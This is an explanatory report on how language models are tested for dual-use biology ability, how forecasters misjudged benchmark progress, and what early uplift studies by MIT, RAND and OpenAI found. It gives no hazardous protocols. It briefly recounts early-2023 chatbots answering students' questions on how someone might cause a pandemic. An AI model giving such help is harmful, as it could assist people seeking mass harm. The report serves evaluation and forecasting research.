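# Surprise in evaluations of language models on scientific tasks, and what it implies for forecasting dual-use ability

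## How language models are tested on science, and what counts as a surprise

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large collections of text and writes text in reply to requests. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can write software, summarise a contract and explain a result in cell biology. Since 2023, governments and nonprofit organisations have tested how well these models do scientific work, especially in biology. For some of these tests, experts and experienced forecasters recorded their predictions beforehand. Models passed a hard virology test years before most experts thought they would, but in a later laboratory trial they helped novices far less than forecasters had predicted.

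Biology attracts this attention because so much of it is dual-use. Dual-use ability is scientific skill that serves beneficial research but could also serve serious harm. A model that can work out why an experiment failed is useful to a vaccine researcher, and also to someone who intends harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (UK AISI, 2024) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, prioritised chemical and biological misuse, alongside cyberattacks, because the harm could be especially large in scale. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, adds more practical reasons. Researchers have already studied this kind of misuse closely, and they agree more than in other fields about capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

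### Who does the testing

External evaluators test models independently of the companies that develop them. UK AISI was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

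Outside government, the nonprofit SecureBio writes and runs biology benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and with people. RAND, a policy research organisation, has tested whether models can operate specialist biological software. Active Site runs trials in which people do laboratory work with or without a model's help.

One reason for outside testing is developers' incentives. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that a developer may gain from testing or reporting too little, since evidence of dangerous ability brings extra safety work. But outsiders depend on the developer for access. The public version of a model may refuse questions about hazardous biology, so testing it measures the safeguards as much as the skill.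 Evaluators want a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when someone seriously tries it, rather than what it will do for ordinary users. SecureBio therefore requests versions without safety filters or safety training, and CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI also wants to fine-tune models (train them further on a particular kind of task) but often cannot.

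Testers also have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timetable for one of OpenAI's newest models: access on October 26, preliminary findings on October 30, updated versions on November 6, a final report on November 13 and public release on November 17.

Evaluators rarely publish their questions, partly because a detailed test of hazardous knowledge can spread that knowledge. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends publishing the research question, general method and main findings, sharing detailed threat models only with trusted experts, and restricting access to private datasets and specific model weaknesses even further. Most published work follows a similar division. Evaluators also withhold questions because a model trained on them can recall the answers without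 any skill in the subject. SecureBio shares some tasks with no one and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks that others have seen. It also adds "canary strings", distinctive runs of characters that help to reveal a leaked copy, and reports only summary scores so that developers cannot tune a model to particular items.

This secrecy means readers must take much on trust. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary, but they found that developers' own reports also left out details that posed no obvious hazard, such as the range of possible scores.

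### The ladder of tests

The available tests range from cheap, quick ones that are far from laboratory practice to slow, expensive ones that come much closer to it.

The most basic tests ask knowledge questions. UK AISI's private sets for biology and chemistry each hold more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. A second language model grades the answers using guidance from specialists, who also grade a smaller number themselves as a check. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain that open-ended questions are preferable because a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the wrong options. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge and can produce it on request, but not that it could guide a person through a complex experiment, which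 also takes planning. It is also unclear whether a real user would need the particular facts in the questions, an objection that Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink raised at UK AISI in 2024 in *Long-Form Tasks*. A low score is easier to interpret. Ho and Berg regard poor results as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but consider good results "highly ambiguous".

Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the cause or the remedy, sometimes with a photograph. The best-known set, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, targets tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually learn by practice. A high score is better evidence of practical usefulness than a high score on textbook facts, provided that the faults are realistic. Ho and Berg doubt that they are in one part of LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark. That part uses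 public laboratory instructions with artificial errors inserted, and anyone who wanted the correct version could look it up. Even when the fault is realistic, the question writer has already noticed it and described it usefully, which a novice in the laboratory would have to do alone. A low score suggests that a user who relied on the model would get stuck when an experiment first failed.

At the next level, the model has to complete a longer task. UK AISI's long-form tasks require a written plan that would take a specialist several hours. A grading model scores each plan out of 10, and a plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential. The grading is a weak point. In one early task, human experts checked a small sample of plans that the grading model had passed and marked down more than 70% of them. In multi-step agent tasks, the model also uses software tools, such as web search and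 a programming environment, and decides for itself what to do after each step. For example, one of SecureBio's agent tests requires a model to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers about them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, 2026) found that the seven agents tested could manage the first interactions with specialist software.

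A high score on an agent task shows that the model can do that work itself, so the user's skill matters less. Agent tasks cover only work done on a computer. A low score is less reassuring than on a knowledge test, because one failed step can ruin a long task, and the failure may come from the tools around the model.

Tests on the upper rungs measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with a comparison resource, usually the internet alone. Ideally, an uplift trial assigns people at random to the model or the comparison. Pencharz and colleagues call such studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness. In trials on a screen, participants answer questions or write plans. The company Scale AI described one that took place entirely on computers to limit potential harm, and acknowledged that participants would still have had to translate their knowledge into action.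 A large uplift in such a trial shows that people without training can get useful help from a model, which no test of the model alone can establish. A small uplift may mean that the model is weak, that participants asked it the wrong things, or that the comparison group already had what it needed. Scale AI suspected the last of these in one task, for which the organisers had supplied a key reference paper.

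In a laboratory trial, participants carry out the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public example, with 153 novices over eight weeks. A large uplift in such a trial is the most direct evidence available that a model improves hands-on performance. Ho and Berg warn that it could exaggerate the danger if the task is too simple or the organisers provide equipment that an outsider would struggle to obtain. A small uplift could understate the danger, since a determined person might work for much longer than a trial lasts. The trial may also be too small to detect a real difference when few people in either group finish the task.

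Such trials cannot keep up with new models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes running them separately from commercial releases, ideally every six months, to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are valid. In the scheme UK AISI was piloting in 2024, automated tests took a few days. A concerning or surprising result led to one or two weeks of closer work and, if necessary, several more weeks that could include an uplift trial. UK AISI listed the extent to which the quick tests can substitute for the slow ones as an open scientific question. A misleadingly low score is a particular problem under this scheme because nobody then runs the slower test that could reveal the error.

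### Baselines, elicitation and saturation

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. The score can vary considerably depending on whether the specialists have web access, how much time they get and how they are paid. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when participants received a fixed sum per answer and a bonus for each correct one, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. At SecureBio, experts often answer only a subset of a test, whereas models attempt all of it.

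Test writers also aim for difficulty, which keeps human scores low. PhD holders averaged 38% on UK AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A model that beats such a baseline has outscored specialists on a hard written test, which is different from doing their job. UK AISI also reports many results relative to the baseline, and these are easy to misread. If experts answer 40% of questions correctly, a model that scores 50% higher has answered 60% correctly, not 90%.

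Elicitation is the prompting, tools and settings that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. It can matter as much as a new generation of model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A low score is therefore less reassuring, since better elicitation might have raised it. Evaluators can also overestimate how well a model would do on new questions if they refine their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, so UK AISI keeps separate questions for each purpose.

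Refusals also make models harder to compare. SecureBio's benchmark scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer. This makes sense for measuring ability, but two models may then be scored on rather different sets of questions. In one SecureBio assessment, two older models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two benchmarks, and scored higher than the new model on the rest.

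A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates models. Ho and Berg found that most of the public multiple-choice benchmarks relevant to biological risk had saturated by June 2025, although models had mostly been below the human baselines in early 2023. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard with identical settings for every model, partly to detect saturation. Saturation removes forecasters' evidence just when progress has been fastest. They then have to forecast scores on a harder test, often one with few past scores to extrapolate from.

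### Defining and measuring surprise

Surprise is the gap, in either direction, between a result and a forecast recorded before it. Measuring it requires a dated forecast, a result, and a resolution rule, set in advance, for comparing the two. "AI will soon match virologists" has no such rule. "By the end of 2028, a publicly available model will score above the median virologist on this test, without further training" comes much closer, though it should also specify how many attempts the model gets. Astonishment after the event does not qualify, because people are poor at remembering what they used to expect.

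UK AISI writes down its methods, baselines and scoring rules before it receives a model. These provide most of what is needed to score a forecast, but someone still has to make the forecast by assigning numbers to the possible outcomes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected such forecasts for the Active Site laboratory trial from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

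A forecast can be wrong about when models will reach a score. The Virology Capabilities Test produced this kind of surprise in early 2025. A forecast can also be wrong about how large an effect will be, as happened with the laboratory trial, where the organisers had already chosen the models and dates and only the amount of help was in doubt. Both errors can occur together, since models may reach expert scores early and still be of modest use to a beginner.

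People can also be surprised by what a score means. Models might reach a score when expected, but the score might imply much less, or much more, about practical help than people had assumed. A researcher at the nonprofit METR (2026) wrote that after models began to beat experts on biology benchmarks, it remained unclear how far this translated into uplift for novices. Moving from uplift to danger takes a further step. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, holds that inferring a change in biological risk from test results requires a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, in what setting and by what path. Measuring surprise about what a score means therefore requires a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that novices with a model will do twice as well in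 the laboratory if models match experts on a given written test.

Late discovery is easily mistaken for a surprise about timing. A model may have an ability for months before anyone tests it or finds the prompts and tools that bring it out. Suppose a new benchmark appears in April and a model released the previous September passes it at once. The model has had the ability since at least September, though no one measured it until April. Whether a forecaster was wrong depends on which date the resolution rule uses. UK AISI plots its results by the date of a model's first release, which helps, but it tested later versions of some models from before 2025. The plotted abilities may therefore look older than they were, which UK AISI notes could make progress appear slower than it has been.

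When forecasters give probabilities, a standard measure of surprise is −log₂(*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that some model will match the expert baseline on a test by December, and another gives a 10% chance. If a model does match it, the first forecaster's surprise is 1 bit and the second's is about 3.3 bits, slightly more than for three heads in a row. If no model does, the second forecaster's surprise is only 0.15 bits, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance. The measure doesn't show whether models did better or worse than forecast, so that has to be stated separately.

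A single large surprise value is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten. A well-calibrated forecaster who made ten such forecasts should expect about 4.7 bits of surprise in total. If four of the ten events happened, the total would be about 14 bits, which would be stronger evidence of bad forecasting.

Many forecasts of AI progress give only a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A median is enough to tell how many years early or late the event came, but measuring the surprise in bits also requires the spread of dates the forecaster considered plausible. Suppose the median is 2032 and the event happens in 2027. The surprise is about 2.3 bits if the forecaster gave a 20% chance to 2027 or earlier, but about 6.6 bits if they gave it 1%. A group's median has the same limitation,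 and disagreement among its members can't substitute for each member's spread, since ten people can all name 2032 while each is very unsure.

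## 2022: forecasts of benchmark scores, and why the scores outran them

At the start of 2022, researchers could predict a large language model's loss quite precisely before they trained it. A model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how bad those guesses are on average. Loss falls steadily as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training text and computing power in the right proportions. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and they form nearly straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. Test scores were much harder to predict. A developer could estimate the loss of a model ten times larger without knowing whether it could add three-digit numbers.

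### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explained how performance on a single task can change quickly while a model's loss barely moves. Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any single task is a tiny part of it. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, showed a similar jump. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, when guessing would give 25%, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored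 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues worried that developers could miss harmful abilities. Tests on a small model might not reveal an ability that a larger one would have, and because people can ask a model about anything, its developer might not learn of an ability until somebody asked for it. The predictable fall in loss also made large models a safer investment, which gave companies good reason to keep building them.

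A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the jumps a name, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near random guessing up to some model size and then climb. The paper lists dozens of examples, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

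Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell when a word is used in the same sense twice, are a warning against reading too much into a failure. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without those changes, mostly because it was much larger.

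The benefits of a prompting method could also emerge only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. An evaluator who had tried this on small models could reasonably have given up on it, and would then have underestimated what large models could do.

### The scoring-rule explanation

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. If the grader gives credit only when all ten are right, the model succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

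| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.70 has learned a great deal, but its score hardly changes. Another improvement of the same size, to 0.90, raises the score from about 3% to 35%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model at 0.50 has about a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would make the model look completely unable to do the task.

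Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as models got larger when an answer counted only if every digit was right. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the models improved gradually with size. They also added test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance when every digit had to be right.

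Schaeffer and colleagues then found that two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. Under the second rule, a model can give the correct option much more probability than before, but its score doesn't rise until that option overtakes the others. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with a measure that accounts for the probability given to the correct option, the jumps disappeared. They could also produce jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough pass mark.

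This convincingly explains many published graphs, but the formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is a simplification. In the extreme case, a model that either knows a method or doesn't would get all ten steps right or none, and with *p* = 0.80 it would succeed 80% of the time rather than 11%. Schaeffer and colleagues also said that real emergent abilities might exist alongside the illusory ones.

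The scoring rule explanation is less useful for forecasting. Wei and colleagues had already considered it. On six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss improved while accuracy was still flat, but they could not tell from this at what size accuracy would start to rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still stressed how unpredictable the jumps were.

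To forecast the score, rather than fit a smooth curve to it afterwards, someone would need to know how quickly *p* will rise, how many steps the task takes and how correlated the errors are. Small mistakes in estimating *p* also become large mistakes about the score. A forecaster who expects *p* to be 0.85 when it turns out to be 0.95 is wrong by 10 points on each step, but by 40 points on the ten-step task (20% against 60%). Partial credit would make the score rise more steadily, but for some purposes only a complete answer is useful, as with a computer program that may not run if one line is wrong.

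### The 2022 tournament

The graphs in this dispute plot scores against model size. Forecasters usually have to predict scores for a given date, so they also need to guess how large models will be by then and what else developers will have improved.

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post that Williams wrote with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change until the end of October, first alone and then in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

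By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Three of these were about scores on the language-model benchmarks MATH (competition problems with free-form answers), MMLU, and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

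| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result carried about 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. The experts did better on all four questions, although they never gave the actual outcome a probability as high as 50%. There may have been very few experts, however. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counted between five and nine AI experts on the questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If similar numbers of experts answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the expert figures substantially.

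The olympiad question also involved some luck. Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the contest usually has two hard problems and that year had only one, which neither model solved. The other five were no harder than problems AI systems could already do. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold, and the forecasts would have looked better for at least another year. Luck of this kind can't explain the misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which have far more questions.

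### Why the forecasts were too low

In July 2022, while the forecasters were still working, Google's Minerva, a model trained further on mathematical text, raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that in the first round the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had nearly reached that score two years early. He suggests that some forecasters may have run out of time to take Minerva into account, and that the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about it. Both groups could revise their forecasts until October. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, but both groups still gave the actual outcome a low probability.

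Some participants knew that earlier forecasts of this kind had been too low. In August 2021 Steinhardt had commissioned predictions from the forecasting company Hypermind, whose forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. One of the tournament's participants cited this as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

The scoring-rule arithmetic may account for some of the jump on MATH, since a problem can take many steps and only the final answer counts. If every problem took ten independent steps, raising *p* from about 0.77 to 0.93 would raise the score from 7% to 50%. This is an illustration, since real problems vary in length. The arithmetic explains little of the rise on MMLU, where many questions test knowledge and don't need a long chain of steps.

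Forecasters also seem to have expected too little growth in spending and too little algorithmic progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their expectations with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Forecasters also expected slower algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from less computing power. The superforecasters' range works out at a 1.2- to 1.6-fold gain a year, and Epoch's at 1.6- to 4.5-fold.

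These differences compound. If we take the middle of each range and ignore changes in hardware prices, the superforecasters' figures imply that effective computing power would slightly more than double in two years, while Epoch's imply that it would increase about nineteenfold. The comparison is rough, because the ranges cover different periods and Epoch's figures are themselves estimates. It also doesn't explain why the experts did better on the benchmarks, since their expectations about spending and algorithms were only a little higher than the superforecasters'.

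Steinhardt published his own forecasts, with his reasoning, in July 2022, just after Minerva. He listed the ways in which models might improve at mathematics over the next year and estimated how much each would add. The best score rose by about 18 points, to 69.6% in June 2023, slightly below his median. Most of the improvements on his list happened, although he had expected only some of them to. He had also forgotten that larger models would be trained on more data. His MMLU forecast was a little too low, but the result was well within his range, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. So it was possible to make reasonable forecasts in 2022, at least for one year ahead and once Minerva's result was known.

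He thought the tournament's experts had been too confident about the extremes. For MATH in 2024, his median was almost the same as theirs, but he gave a 5% chance to scores above 97.5%, while they gave the same chance to scores above 95%. He attributed the difference to practice at judging uncertainty. Superforecasters have plenty of such practice, but Hadshar notes that their record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is limited evidence that it carries over to technical fields.

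Some of the information relevant to the forecasts was also secret within OpenAI. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one tournament participant said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

It was also sometimes unclear which results should count. In 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, and a commenter on the same post saw nothing in the Metaculus question that excluded this. Another replied that the questions were meant to cover only models without a calculator, since a program can solve some contest problems by trying every possible answer, but conceded that the Metaculus question may not have stated this restriction. Someone interested in what a user could do with the model and ordinary software would have counted the result.

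### Four questions about one technology

The four questions were closely related, so as evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, the four misses are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. Better language models would raise scores on all three benchmarks and make an olympiad gold more likely. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the probabilities allow, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The true figure is somewhere between these, and probably much nearer the second. For the experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. Even after allowing for the links between the questions, the superforecasters still look too pessimistic about language models.

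The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, which gives little support to the idea that forecasters underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

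Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute notes that the choice of questions favored the simple rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Extending the trend would have helped much less with MATH in the summer of 2022, when the best score had just risen from 7% to 50%.

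Even within AI, the direction of the error depended on the measure. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So low expectations about computing power can't explain why they underestimated benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a later survey in which the median benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, with one clear underestimate, on a cybersecurity test.

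## 2023 and 2024: the first tests of help with biology

The benchmarks that forecasters misjudged in 2022 measured mathematics, exam knowledge and reading, and a model could do well on all of them without being useful to a biologist. In 2023 researchers began to test whether chatbots helped people with dual-use biology. The first exercise caused alarm. Two larger studies, published in early 2024, found no statistically significant benefit. Many readers read too much into these results when they concluded that models added little, since the studies were still small, safeguards hindered some participants, and developers soon released better models.

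### A classroom exercise

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues described a one-hour class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors with no scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group used one computer to ask GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots answered most of the questions. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified dangerous agents, language models would make them accessible to people with little or no laboratory training.

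The exercise showed that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak, but it couldn't measure uplift. No group worked without a chatbot, so nobody knows how much the students would have found in an hour with only a search engine. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks. The findings rest on what each group reported at the end of the hour, and nobody did any laboratory work.

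Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. They published because they found the results worrying enough to need attention, and they recommended that outside specialists test new models before release.

### RAND's planning study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, added the missing comparison between teams with and without a chatbot. It reported a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of an adversary. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, each using a different model. RAND assigned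 the teams at random and did not name the models, which were those available in summer 2023.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for feasibility. They met for two days to discuss their disagreements and then gave final scores. RAND combined the biological score *b* and the operational score *o* as √(*b* × *o*), so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. For example, a plan with scores of 8 and 2 gets 4 instead of the ordinary average of 5.

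Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, which means if chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range RAND called satisfactory.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The eight main teams with a chatbot scored between 1.98 and 5.11. RAND also gave chatbots to three extra teams with different backgrounds. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third knew a lot about language models but lacked experience in biology, and it scored 5.24, the highest in the study. RAND attributed this to careful reading rather than to the model. The score may also be too high, because only four specialists graded the plan and they skipped the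 group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial, with 100 participants working alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly gave half the participants GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered five written research questions, spending about 20 to 30 minutes on each. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

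| Average gain with GPT-4, in points on a ten-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The model had no clear effect on how original the answers were, how long they took or how difficult participants found the tasks. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, but these differences weren't significant either.

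The completeness gains are hard to interpret because language models write long, detailed answers, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down. OpenAI could not tell whether participants with GPT-4 knew more or only recorded more.

OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The "at most" is hard to justify, because the gain of 0.88 for experts was a best estimate, and the true figure could as easily have been higher as lower.

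### What the null results could rule out

The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* reported that AI appeared to pose only a slight risk, though it included OpenAI's caution that the finding was inconclusive. An online forum post about the other study was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. A study can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the study is too small to detect it. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

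RAND's study had little statistical power. Its published scores imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. The average plan scored about 3.5, so an improvement of 0.8 would be considerable. Mouton and colleagues said they could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. If 1 point was the smallest observed gap that would have counted as statistically significant, the study would have missed a true benefit of that size about half the time.

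The researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but also concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models of summer 2023. The low scores in every group show that the participants found the task hard, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot made it slightly easier.

OpenAI's trial had more participants but also made many comparisons. It tested two groups of people on five tasks, using five measures, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, these would produce 2.5 false positives on average even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If it counted all 50, the threshold for each was 0.1%.

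This makes real effects much harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a single comparison at the 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). At the 0.1% threshold, the gain must be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics had objected to the correction for this reason. Their objection is strong if total accuracy was the obvious main measure from the start, but the correction is still needed if someone picked that measure afterwards because it gave the best result. OpenAI also pointed out that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, and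 that missing a real effect may be worse in a safety test.

The scoring could also hide help. Walsh noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. Someone who made one early mistake could score about as badly as someone who had found almost nothing. A strict scoring rule can hide a model's progress on a ten-step problem in the same way.

### Refusals and written tasks

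In RAND's study, one of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but some teams spent time checking its claims. The study therefore tested the chatbots' safeguards as well as the models' abilities.

In OpenAI's trial, the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts gained more from GPT-4, but the trial can't separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of having a less restricted model.

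Participants in both studies did only written tasks, so neither study could show whether a chatbot would help when an experiment went wrong. OpenAI's participants also used GPT-4 without its web browsing and data analysis tools, and it could have been more helpful with them.

Both comparison groups had full internet access, and OpenAI found that relevant information was easier to find online than it had expected. That left less room for uplift and suggests that lack of information was not the main obstacle. RAND consulted a database of roughly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon.

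### Three sets of questions

While these trials were being debated, new question sets made it faster to compare models. GPQA (2023) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores. Specialists who had or were studying for PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later judged to be flawed. Despite spending more than half an hour per question with web access, skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

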